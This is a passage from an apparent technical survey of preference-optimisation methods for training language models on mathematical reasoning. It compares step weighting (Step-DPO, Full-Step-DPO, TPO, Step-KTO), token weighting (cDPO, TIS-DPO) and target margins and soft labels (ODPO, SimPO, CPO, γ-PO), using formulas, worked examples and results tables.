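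People also seem to recognise critical steps. Fifty students saw five solutions, each with four steps marked, one selected by GPO and three at random, and chose the most important of the four. On average 66% chose GPO's step, against the 25% expected from guessing. Five problems are too few to say much about how general this is. Generating the completions made data preparation take 1.8 times as long, and accuracy stopped improving beyond about 12 completions per step.

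ISLA, the method of Zhao and colleagues, goes through reference solutions step by step. At each position, it treats the reference step as preferred and the model's own next step as rejected. This gives one pair per step, including many trivial ones. To remove those, ISLA scores each reference step by multiplying its relative accuracy (the earlier name for its advantage) by its average negative log-probability per token. A step that raises the model's accuracy from 0.25 to 0.75 and has an average log-probability of $-0.8$ per token scores $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. A routine line that raises accuracy by 0.05, with an average of $-0.1$, scores 0.005.

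The first factor, relative accuracy, compares the reference step with the steps the model would write itself, because the value before a step is an average over those steps. The rejected step is roughly a sample from them, so choosing reference steps with high relative accuracy amounts to choosing pairs with a large expected gap in value.

The selection matters because ISLA never checks that the rejected step is wrong. At many positions the model's step will be correct but differently worded, and DPO would then penalise it, which is the problem that step-level training was supposed to solve. The selection makes such pairs less common but cannot exclude them, since a model that usually goes wrong at a given position may still write a good step in the one sample used for the pair.

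With this selection, Zhao and colleagues report better accuracy than standard DPO from 12% as many preferred tokens. They also criticise the Step-DPO dataset for being too easy. They sampled 16 solutions to each of its problems, and for 75.6% of the problems at least half were correct. Any pipeline that relies on the model's own correct solutions has some bias towards easy problems, because a problem that the model never solves cannot supply a preferred step. ISLA can use those problems, and keeps only problems that the model failed in all eight attempts.

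Training can also combine comparisons at different scales. MDPO (multi-granularity DPO, 2025) compares whole solutions, inferences between steps and individual steps. Step-Controlled DPO similarly mixes ordinary and branched pairs. The argument for mixing is that step pairs don't show how to organise a complete solution, while whole-solution pairs are poor at showing where errors occur.

All these datasets also become outdated during training. They contain mistakes the model made at the start, but after a few hundred updates it may have stopped making some of them and begun making others. The remedy is to rebuild the pairs with the updated model and train again. Pang and colleagues found that such rounds substantially improved whole-solution DPO on GSM8K. For step pairs, each round requires locating errors again, which takes far more work than checking final answers.

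### What stays uniform

Step-DPO gives every pair the same coefficient, $\beta/2$, at the start of training, however serious the error. Consider two incorrect steps that follow the same prefix, where the preferred step has a value of 0.9. The model usually corrects the first error and succeeds 70% of the time, but it succeeds only 5% of the time after the second. The value gaps are 0.2 and 0.85, yet the two pairs contribute the same loss if their log-ratios are equal, and neither has a finite target at which training should stop. Selection methods such as ISLA use the size of the gap to decide whether to keep a pair, then discard the gap once the pair is in the dataset.

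The tokens inside a step also share one coefficient, so Step-DPO still penalises the correct product $100 \times 28$ along with 1400. Finer steps would reduce this, but a judge or a completing model would have to assess the text at each additional boundary.

Step-DPO takes one step from a successful continuation and discards the rest, so the final multiplication that gives 2800 earns no credit. It also discards everything after the first error in the rejected solution. This avoids penalising valid deductions from a false number, but it loses any later, unrelated mistake. If a solution misreads the problem in step 2 and divides by zero in step 6, only the misreading enters the dataset. The model learns about the division error only if it is the first error in another of its solutions.

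## Weighting every step of a solution by its score

In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) keep every step of both solutions, including those that Step-DPO discards, and give each its own coefficient. A PRM scores every step from 0 to 1. Training then pushes hardest on the high-scoring steps of the preferred solution and the low-scoring steps of the rejected one, and nobody has to find the first error. (A PRM can also replace the judge in Step-DPO itself, as in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which labels steps with Math-Shepherd's PRM.)

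### From scores to weights

Write $q_k$ for the score of step $k$. Full-Step-DPO takes the DPO gradient, split into steps, and multiplies each step's term by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{k=1}^{m} \alpha^w_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s^w_k \mid x, s^w_{<k}) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha^l_j \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s^l_j \mid x, s^l_{<j})\right]$$

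The weights come from a softmax over the scores in each solution, with the sign reversed for the rejected one:

$$\alpha^w_k = \frac{e^{\gamma q^w_k}}{\sum_i e^{\gamma q^w_i}}, \qquad \alpha^l_j = \frac{e^{-\gamma q^l_j}}{\sum_i e^{-\gamma q^l_i}}$$

Xu and colleagues call $\gamma$ the reward temperature. A softmax temperature normally divides the scores, but $\gamma$ multiplies them, so a higher $\gamma$ makes the weights less equal. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ still uses the unweighted gap between the whole solutions. In general no loss function has exactly this gradient, but a program can compute it by treating $\sigma(-\Delta)$ as a constant when it differentiates.

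Suppose a rejected solution has three correct steps followed by two bad ones, with the scores below.

| Step | Score | Weight, $\gamma = 0$ | Weight, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Weight, $\gamma = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, correct | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 2, correct | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 3, correct | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| 4, incorrect | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| 5, incorrect | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
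| Steps 1 to 3 together | | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.03 |

Xu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$, which still puts half of the downward push on the three correct steps, compared with 60% under equal weights. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, one weight can be at most $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times another in the same solution, and real scores rarely span the full range. In one wrong solution from the paper, the PRM gave 0.93 to a correct sum and 0.36 to a step that adds in the price of CDs the buyer decided against, so the bad step's weight is only 1.33 times the good one's.

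The way the method chooses pairs makes the weights even more similar. It samples 32 solutions per problem, then pairs the four correct solutions that have the highest average scores with the four incorrect solutions that have the lowest. Because the rejected solutions have low averages, they tend to have few high-scoring steps to protect. If all of a rejected solution's scores are below 0.2, its weights differ by at most about 10%.

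### Training the PRM on final answers

The PRM takes unusually little compute to build. Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step 1 if the solution's final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Math-Shepherd instead samples completions from every step, which would take another 2,560 completions per problem with ten-step solutions and eight completions per step.

Copying labels looks crude, since it marks the sound opening of a failed solution as 0. It works because the same opening, or one like it, also occurs in solutions that succeed. Suppose that 20 sampled solutions to $64^2 - 36^2$ begin with the five sound steps, and 19 of them reach 2800. The PRM sees nineteen labels of 1 and one of 0 for the same text. If a fraction $p$ of the labels is 1, the training loss for a score $q$ is

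$$-p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = p$, here 0.95. That fraction estimates the value of the partial solution under the model that wrote the samples. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023), in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*, prove the same result for squared error.

Most longer openings occur only once in the sample, so the PRM has to generalise from similar text. A PRM that memorised its training data would give every step of a solution the same score, so the weights would be equal. Training for a single epoch, as Xu and colleagues did, makes memorisation less likely.

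Experiments on these PRMs gave mixed results. Xu and colleagues used theirs to choose the best of 15 solutions, and adding more completions per step changed accuracy by only about a point. However, Lightman and colleagues found that reward models trained on step labels beat those trained on final answers at every data size when choosing among 500 solutions. Both experiments test how well a model ranks finished solutions, whereas weighting depends on scores for unfinished ones. Yu, Gao and Wang found encouraging evidence for such scores in Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Search guided by a label-copying model solved 78.7% of the puzzles, against 11% without search. But when Xu and colleagues used their PRM to guide search step by step, it usually did worse than majority voting. They suggest that the PRM is poor at distinguishing good early steps from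 bad ones.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) also provides some theoretical support. It proves that, if the data cover the relevant solutions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step labels, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps. These factors can still be large in practice.

Even a perfect PRM of this kind would measure the value after each step, whereas the weights should reflect how much the step changed that value. In the example above, step 4 lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.2, but step 5 gets the largest weight because it has the lowest score, even though it may be a valid deduction from the false result before it. In successful solutions, value tends to rise towards the end, so the weights favour late steps over the early step that made the problem easy. Weights based on each step's advantage, which is the change in value it causes,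 would better reflect its contribution.

The scores also depend on which model's success they predict. All the solutions used to train the PRM came from Qwen2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. The PRM may therefore give high scores to steps after which a weaker model usually fails.

### Gains over Step-DPO

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives percentage accuracies.

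| Model | MATH, before | MATH, Step-DPO | MATH, Full-Step-DPO | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, Step-DPO | GSM8K, Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 77.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 31.8 | 35.0 | 78.5 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 | 86.4 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 54.9 | 55.4 | 88.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

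Full-Step-DPO leads in all eight comparisons, by an average of 1.4 points on MATH and 1.5 on GSM8K. If we treat the results as independent, the standard error of a difference is a little under 1 point on MATH and between 1.2 and 1.6 on GSM8K, so only the Llama result on MATH is convincing by itself. The consistent lead across all eight comparisons is better evidence. Full-Step-DPO also beats Step-DPO with all four models on two harder test sets, one of university-level science problems and one of Chinese entrance exam questions, and leads by 0.7 to 0.9 points on the average of five easier ones.

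The two largest leads on MATH are with Mistral and Llama, the models for which Step-DPO had the least suitable data. Xu and colleagues trained the Step-DPO versions of these models themselves on the public Step-DPO dataset. That dataset can't contain the Llama model's own mistakes, because Xu and colleagues had fine-tuned that model themselves. For DeepSeekMath and Qwen2, they tested the Step-DPO models that Lai and colleagues had released, and the leads on MATH are 0.3 and 0.5 points.

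Full-Step-DPO also uses more data. It makes 16 pairs of whole solutions from each problem, while the Step-DPO dataset has one pair of single steps per problem. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra data rather than from weighting the steps.

### Weights that sum to one

The weights in each solution add up to one, whereas plain DPO gives every step a weight of one. Xu and colleagues say that their method becomes plain DPO as $\gamma$ approaches zero, but this isn't quite right. In that limit the bracket in the gradient is

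$$\frac{1}{m}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{n}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

which is the DPO bracket with each solution's gradient divided by its number of steps.

Dividing by the number of steps would hardly matter if every solution had the same number. Xu and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its gradients, so a constant factor almost cancels. When the number of steps varies, the division reduces the influence of problems with long solutions relative to problems with short ones, and within a pair it gives more weight per step to the solution with fewer steps.

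The second effect can change the direction of training. Take the earlier example of gradient entanglement, with $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and an inner product of 5. Under DPO, the preferred solution's log-probability changed by $-1$ and the rejected one's by $-4$. If the preferred solution has four steps and the rejected one six, dividing by step count changes these figures to

$$\frac{4}{4} - \frac{5}{6} \approx +0.17 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{5}{4} - \frac{9}{6} = -0.25$$

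The preferred solution now gains probability and the rejected one loses it, without any PRM. If the preferred solution has more steps than the rejected one, however, the division makes displacement worse. In this example, the division changes the balance between the two solutions by a factor of 1.5, about as much as the scores change the balance between the best and worst steps in the table of weights. The division could therefore account for a good part of any advantage over plain DPO, which did very badly in these experiments, as a later section describes.

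The paper's test of $\gamma$ only partly separates the effect of the scores from the effect of dividing by step count. On MetaMath-Mistral-7B, accuracy was highest at a middle value of $\gamma$ and fell when $\gamma$ was very low or very high. Every weighted run includes the division, so a peak in the middle suggests that the scores themselves help, though this result comes from only one model. Because Xu and colleagues identify the lower limit of $\gamma$ with plain DPO, they never measure what the division contributes. An experiment could measure this by giving every step the weight $1/m$ or $1/n$, keeping the same pairs, and comparing the result with both plain DPO and the full method.

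In the limit of high $\gamma$, only the highest-scoring step of the preferred solution and the lowest-scoring step of the rejected one count. Xu and colleagues liken this to Step-DPO, but the two steps follow different text and may be unrelated. We can therefore learn little from the drop at high $\gamma$ about comparing single steps after a shared prefix, as Step-DPO does.

### Weighting steps by similarity

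In *TPO* (Tree Preference Optimization), Liao, Chu and Wang (2024) weight steps by how closely they resemble their counterparts rather than by quality. They start from the Step-DPO dataset, branch off its correct solutions to get ten solutions per problem, and have ChatGPT score each from $-100$ to 100. Training uses every pair in the ranked list. A pair counts for more when its scores differ more and when its two solutions are further apart in the model's current ranking, especially near the top.

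Within each pair of solutions $i$ and $j$, TPO replaces the implicit reward gap with

$$\sum_k \big(1 + \cos(e^i_k, e^j_k)\big)\,\big(\hat r_\theta(s^i_k) - \hat r_\theta(s^j_k)\big)$$

where $e_k$ is an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of step $k$, and $\hat r_\theta(s_k)$ is the step's own share of the implicit reward. Unrelated steps have a weight of about 1 and near-identical ones a weight of about 2. Liao and colleagues want to help the model tell apart solutions that share many steps. The weight does this when two steps differ only in a wrong number, but it also doubles the push on two correct steps that say the same thing in different words. It can't distinguish an error from a paraphrase. Matching steps by position is another weakness, because one extra step in either solution misaligns everything after it.

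This component, which Liao and colleagues call the adaptive step reward, contributes little. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair per problem | 50.89 | 71.92 |
| DPO, best solution against each of the others | 53.27 | 72.68 |
| TPO without list ranking | 51.99 | 72.16 |
| TPO without step weights | 54.00 | 73.11 |
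| TPO | 54.43 | 73.36 |

Removing the step weights lowers the scores by 0.43 and 0.25 points, while removing the ranking lowers them by 2.44 and 1.20. More than half of TPO's lead over ordinary DPO disappears when DPO can also use the extra solutions. The small effect of the step weights seems real. Liao and colleagues repeated training 20 times with and without them, which is rare in this literature, and found differences of 0.2 to 0.65 points on each test set, all significant at the 5% level. The repeated runs rule out chance variation in training, but not in the choice of test problems.

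### Labels instead of pairs

The weights in Full-Step-DPO are always positive, so a correct step in a rejected solution still gets a downward push, only a smaller one. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, use a loss in which the sign can change from step to step. It extends KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which trains on single answers labelled good or bad and needs no pairs. For a solution with log-ratio $\ell = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the KTO loss, with its weighting constants set to 1, is

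$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(\ell - z)\big) \text{ if good}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z - \ell)\big) \text{ if bad}$$

where $z$ is a baseline that measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. Step-KTO adds a loss of the same form for each step, using the step's own log-ratio and label. A program checks the final answer, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which can see a reference solution, judges the steps.

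At the start of training $\ell$ and $z$ are zero, and the slope of the sigmoid is 1/4. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the step losses are added up with the same weight as the outcome loss, each term pushes a step up or down by 0.025. The total push on a step is then:

| | Correct step | Incorrect step |
|---|---|---|
| Solution with the right answer | +0.05 | 0 |
| Solution with a wrong answer | 0 | −0.05 |

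With these weights, training doesn't lower the probability of sound steps in failed solutions or raise the probability of errors in successful ones. This is close to what critics of treating all steps alike asked for. With other weights, or if training averages the step losses instead of adding them, the cancellation is only partial.

Lin, Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Step-KTO for three rounds. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 53.4% to 63.2%, compared with 60.6% for KTO on outcomes alone. KTO is the right control because only the step labels differ, but the lead of 2.6 points is less than one standard error. With two 70-billion-parameter models, the leads were 0.6 and 1.0 points. They also ran Step-DPO for one round. It reached 56.8%, compared with 59.4% for Step-KTO after one round, and this difference is also too small to show which method is better.

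They also used a separate model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to look for reasoning mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer. The share with at least one bad step fell from 27.3% to 19.9% with Step-KTO, and to 21.1% with KTO. Most of the improvement was therefore possible with KTO alone, which uses no step labels. This is evidence against the worry that training on outcomes entrenches bad reasoning, at least for problems with open-ended answers.

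More recent work also combines the two signals in online reinforcement learning, where the model writes new solutions throughout training. For example, *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its step scores from a frozen PRM.

### Weighting single tokens

When a step is only partly wrong, a single weight for the whole step also penalises the correct part, so some methods weight individual tokens instead. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) looked for the token after which a wrong solution can rarely be completed correctly. They completed each solution 64 times from every token, and defined the critical token as the first after which no completion succeeds and fewer than 5% succeed from any later point. In one solution it was the word "owed", and using "paid" instead would have led to more correct answers. When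 they banned the critical token and let the model choose another, about 30% of single attempts succeeded.

In 65 of 100 GSM8K solutions and 87 of 100 MATH solutions, the critical token was not the error that people had marked. In GSM8K, it came after the marked error about as often as before it. Value and correctness therefore differ for tokens, as they do for steps.

Generating so many completions takes a lot of compute, so the training method, cDPO, estimates the weights from two fine-tuned models, one trained on correct solutions and the other on incorrect ones. A rejected token gets a weight near 1 if the first model gives it a low probability and the second gives it a high one, and a weight near 0 if both give it a high probability. Preferred tokens all keep a weight of 1. Averaged over three models, cDPO scored 77.2% on GSM8K and 33.4% on MATH500, compared with 75.4% and 32.3% for DPO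 with a likelihood term.

These comparisons have the same flaw as those for Full-Step-DPO. Shrinking the weights on only the rejected tokens shifts the balance towards the preferred solution, which should reduce displacement regardless of which rejected tokens get which weights. Lin, Liang and colleagues also doubled the learning rate to make up for the smaller weights, which doubled the push on preferred tokens. Shuffling the weights among the rejected tokens would have shown whether their placement matters.

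Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) ran a control of this kind in *TIS-DPO*, but for safety training rather than mathematics. They weight tokens in both answers by comparing a model trained with DPO to one trained with the preferences reversed. With these weights, 96.7% of a Llama-2 model's answers to harmful prompts were safe, compared with 74.9% with equal weights and 21% with random ones. The gap between estimated and equal weights is good evidence that it can matter which tokens get more weight. The random result is harder to interpret because the paper describes the random weights as lying between $-0.5$ and 1.5. If they were evenly spread, a quarter of them were negative and pushed their tokens the wrong way.

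## Target margins and other ways to use the strength of a preference

Weighting steps and tokens changes how much each part of a pair of solutions contributes to training. A pair can also include the strength of the preference, meaning how much better the preferred text is than the rejected one. Step-DPO discards this information, but other methods use it, most often as a target margin. Most of these methods come from work on chatbots, and researchers have tried only a few on reasoning.

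### Three meanings of "margin"

Papers use the word for three different quantities:

- The implicit reward gap, $\Delta$, comes from the model in training and changes with every update.
- The target margin, $m$, is a number that the loss subtracts from $\Delta$. The researcher sets it, either directly or through a formula.
- The score difference, $d$, comes from outside. An annotator, a reward model or a language model acting as judge scores both texts, and the scores stay fixed during training.

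Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give the example of advice on work stress. Hiking at weekends scores 0.9, stretching during breaks 0.8 and drinking more alcohol 0.1, so hiking scores 0.1 more than stretching and 0.8 more than drinking. But at the start of DPO training, the implicit reward gap is zero for both pairs, and a fixed target margin would also be the same for both.

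Terminology varies between papers. Sun and colleagues call the implicit reward gap the "reward margin", while Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, call the score difference the "ground-truth margin". The two quantities are also on different scales. A difference of 3 on a ten-point rating scale has no natural equivalent in units of $\Delta$, so a method that turns scores into margins needs a conversion factor.

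### How each option changes the gradient

A score difference can set a target margin, a weight on the loss or a soft label. A soft label $p$ is the probability that the preferred text really is the better one, which plain DPO takes to be 1. In each case, the gradient for a pair has the form

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, c\,\big(g_w - g_l\big)$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are again the gradients of the two texts' log-probabilities. Only the coefficient $c$ differs.

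| Method | Loss for one pair | Coefficient $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $\sigma(-\Delta)$ |
| Target margin $m$ | $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$ | $\sigma(m-\Delta)$ |
| Loss weight $w$ | $-w\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $w\,\sigma(-\Delta)$ |
| Soft label $p$ | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $p - \sigma(\Delta)$ |

With $m = 1$, $w = 2$ and $p = 0.9$, the coefficients are as follows.

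| Gap $\Delta$ | Plain DPO | Target margin | Loss weight | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 1.762 | 0.781 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.538 | 0.169 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.238 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.036 | −0.082 |

A target margin $m$ makes little difference while the model ranks the pair badly, because the gradient coefficient $\sigma(m-\Delta)$ is already close to its maximum of 1. Its effect grows as the model learns the pair. When $\Delta$ is large and positive, the coefficient is about $e^m$ times its value without a margin, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, or 2.7 times when $m$ is 1. A loss weight multiplies the gradient by the same factor throughout, so it also amplifies pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round, some of which may be mislabelled.

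The options differ most on near-ties. If two texts have the same score, a margin proportional to the score difference is zero, so the loss is plain DPO, with an initial coefficient of 0.5. A weight proportional to the score difference removes the pair from training. A soft label of 0.5 gives no push at first, then pulls the model back if a gap opens. A positive margin can therefore reduce a doubtful pair's share of the total push only by strengthening the push on clearer pairs.

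### Why a target margin is not a target

With hard labels, where the same text always wins, training keeps widening the gap past the target margin $m$, although the name suggests it would stop there. At $\Delta = m$ the loss is 0.693 and the coefficient is one half, the same values at which plain DPO begins. If $m$ is 1, the loss falls to 0.127 at a gap of 3 and to 0.007 at a gap of 6, and it never reaches a minimum. Subtracting $m$ shifts the whole loss curve, so a pair has the same influence at a gap of $\Delta + m$ as it would have at $\Delta$ in plain DPO. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $m$ at 1, the difference between the log-ratios must grow by a further 10 to produce this shift.

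Soft labels do have a finite optimum. The coefficient $p - \sigma(\Delta)$ is zero when

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which is 2.2 for $p = 0.9$. Beyond that point the coefficient is negative and training narrows the gap again, as in the last row of the table.

A squared loss also has a finite optimum. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues proposed to stop DPO from widening gaps without limit, minimises

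$$\left(\frac{\Delta}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

as Rho sets it out. The optimum is $\Delta = 1/2$ for every pair, however strong the preference. Replacing 1/2 with a scaled score difference would give each pair its own target.

Even a finite optimum determines only the gap between the preferred and rejected texts. Both texts can still become less likely during training, so these losses do not rule out likelihood displacement.

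### Offsets and fixed margins

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) introduced DPO with an offset (ODPO), in which the target margin increases with the score difference. Chittepu and colleagues note that a reward model both labels the pairs and supplies the margins.

The loss follows from a small change to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a judge perceives each text's reward with some random error, $r + \varepsilon$, where the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution. The difference between two such errors has a logistic distribution, so the preferred text seems better with probability $\sigma(r_w - r_l)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Now ask for more, that the preferred text should seem better by at least $m$:

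$$P\big(r_w + \varepsilon_w > r_l + \varepsilon_l + m\big) = P\big(\varepsilon_l - \varepsilon_w < r_w - r_l - m\big) = \sigma(r_w - r_l - m)$$

Substituting the implicit rewards for $r$ and taking the negative logarithm gives $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$. The derivation also shows that this loss has no minimum because minimising it maximises the probability that the perceived difference exceeds $m$, and increasing $\Delta$ always raises that probability. A loss designed to keep the difference near $m$ would also penalise differences that are too large.

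SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, uses one fixed margin $\gamma$ for all pairs. It also drops the reference model and replaces the implicit reward with the average log-probability per token:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Suppose the two candidate sixth steps for $64^2 - 36^2$, with log-probabilities of $-6$ and $-5$, have 30 and 20 tokens. The rejected step is more probable as a whole, but the preferred one has the higher average log-probability per token, $-0.20$ against $-0.25$. With $\beta$ at 2, the SimPO gap starts at 0.1 instead of zero, and with $\gamma$ at 1 the coefficient is 0.71. To reach a gap of 1, the preferred step's average would have to be 0.5 higher than the rejected step's.

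In the chat experiments by Sun and colleagues, SimPO beat DPO on average with three of four models, by 0.7 to 7.0 points, and lost by 1.0 point with the fourth. It is hard to tell how much the margin contributed, because SimPO also changes the reward and the treatment of length. Chittepu and colleagues tested the margin more cleanly by adding a fixed margin of 1 to ordinary DPO and changing nothing else. Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs rose from 71.15% to 71.18%, and a reward model acting as judge preferred the new model's answers to plain DPO's 54.9% of the time. A fixed margin seems to help DPO a little, but it is the same for strong and weak preferences.

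### When the reference model sets the margin

Plain DPO already contains a margin that varies from pair to pair, as Yang and colleagues show. Let $\delta$ be the log-probability of the preferred text minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\delta_\theta - \beta\,\delta_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

which has the same form as a loss without a reference model and with a target margin of $\beta\,\delta_{\text{ref}}$. If the reference model favours the rejected text, that margin is negative. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ and letting $\beta$ grow without limit gives

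$$\max\big(0,\; \delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta_\theta\big)$$

This is the hinge loss from the literature on ranking, which is zero once the preferred item leads by the required margin.

In the earlier worked table, the reference model gave the correct and wrong solutions to $64^2 - 36^2$ log-probabilities of $-42$ and $-40$, so $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is $-2$. Early in training, $\delta_\theta$ had risen to $-1$. The hinge loss would already be zero at that point, even though the model still gave the wrong solution a higher probability. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight on DPO's gradient was still almost as large as at the start.

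Yang and colleagues report that for 45.5% of pairs in a chat dataset, the reference model favours the rejected answer so strongly that the optimal RLHF model would too. This figure depends on the scale of their reward model, and would be lower if the rewards were on a larger scale. The average reward difference divided by $\beta$ was 0.20, and $\beta$ was 0.1, so the average difference was 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference that small would mean judges were almost evenly split.

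Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), subtracts a further margin:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

This formula cannot work with the probabilities of whole solutions. In the example, with $\gamma$ at 0.25 (the value they used), the margin would be about $5 \times 10^{17}$, and the coefficient would stay at 1 no matter how well the model had learned the pair. Any practical version has to rescale the probabilities.

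In chat tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, against 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions and adjusts for answer length, CPO won 26.6% and DPO 25.1%. The lead was much larger when Yang and colleagues trained the reference model on rejected answers to make it worse. CPO then won 24% to 28% and DPO 15% to 17%, which fits their account of a misaligned reference.

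Another of their experiments fits it less well. To remove negative margins directly, they raised every negative $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ to zero and trained with ordinary DPO. Under a newer judge, that model had a win rate of 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.0% for CPO. Most of CPO's advantage over this baseline must come from something other than avoiding negative margins.

### Soft labels from scores and visit counts

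*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) converts the score difference $d$ into a soft label, $p = \sigma(k d)$, where $k$ is a scaling factor. The formula for the optimum then gives $\Delta = kd$, so the implicit reward gap matches the scaled score difference. For example, if $k$ is 0.5 and a judge rates answers out of 10, scores of 8 and 7 give a label of 0.62 and an optimal gap of 0.5, while scores of 9 and 3 give a label of 0.95 and a gap of 3. The method depends on accurate scores, because if a judge exaggerates small differences, training will reproduce the exaggeration.

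Soft labels can also replace the random labels that the theorem on advantage-weighted learning required, because they give the same expected loss.

Xie, Goyal and colleagues used soft labels for reasoning in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning* (2024). Their method explores a tree of partial solutions. It repeatedly selects a branch, extends it and updates the estimated values along the path, returning more often to branches that look promising. Two steps after the same prefix form a DPO pair, and their visit counts $N_w$ and $N_l$ set the label:

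$$p = \frac{N_w}{N_w + N_l}, \qquad \text{so the optimal gap is } \log\frac{N_w}{N_l}$$

If the search visited one step 30 times and its sibling 10 times, the label is 0.75 and the optimal gap is 1.1. With 11 visits against 10, the label is 0.52 and training hardly separates the steps, whereas a hard label would keep pushing them apart. When $\beta$ is 0.1, though, even the modest label of 0.75 trains the model to multiply the odds between the two steps by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

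Visit counts are a convenient measure of preference strength because the search produces them anyway, but they depend on the search settings as well as the steps. A longer search tends to concentrate extra visits on the better branch, so the label moves towards 1 even if the estimated values stay the same, while more exploration moves it back towards one half.

*Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar loss for routing and knapsack problems, where a program can score every solution exactly. The better solution gets a weight that grows with the reward difference, and the worse one gets a constant weight of 1. A weight of 3 on the better solution gives the same optimum as a soft label of 0.75. Weighting both directions of a comparison therefore behaves like a soft label, whereas weighting only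 the winning direction leaves the optimum infinite.

### Margins that follow the model's own gap

Other methods, such as Sun and colleagues' $\gamma$-PO, need no scores. For each batch, $\gamma$-PO recomputes a separate target margin for every pair from the current implicit reward gaps. It chooses margins that make the loss small, with a penalty for unequal margins. Lowering a margin reduces the loss most where the gap is small, so pairs with smaller gaps get smaller margins. The aim is to learn less from ambiguous pairs.

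The effect on the coefficients is moderate. Suppose the starting margin is 1 and the method changes it to 0.8 for a pair with a gap of 0 and to 1.2 for a pair with a gap of 3. The first coefficient falls from 0.73 to 0.69 and the second rises from 0.12 to 0.14, so the first is still almost five times as large as the second.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on chat, using four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the average of three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 and one from Arena-Hard. "Smoothed DPO" uses the same soft label for every pair.

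| Model | SimPO | SimPO with $\gamma$-PO | DPO | Smoothed DPO | DPO with $\gamma$-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 40.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.9 | 29.0 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.6 | 66.6 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2 | 46.0 | 39.5 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

$\gamma$-PO improved every average score and increased training time by less than 1% on average. With DPO, however, uniform smoothing achieved most of the gain on three of the four models. The adaptive margins were clearly better than uniform smoothing only on Gemma.

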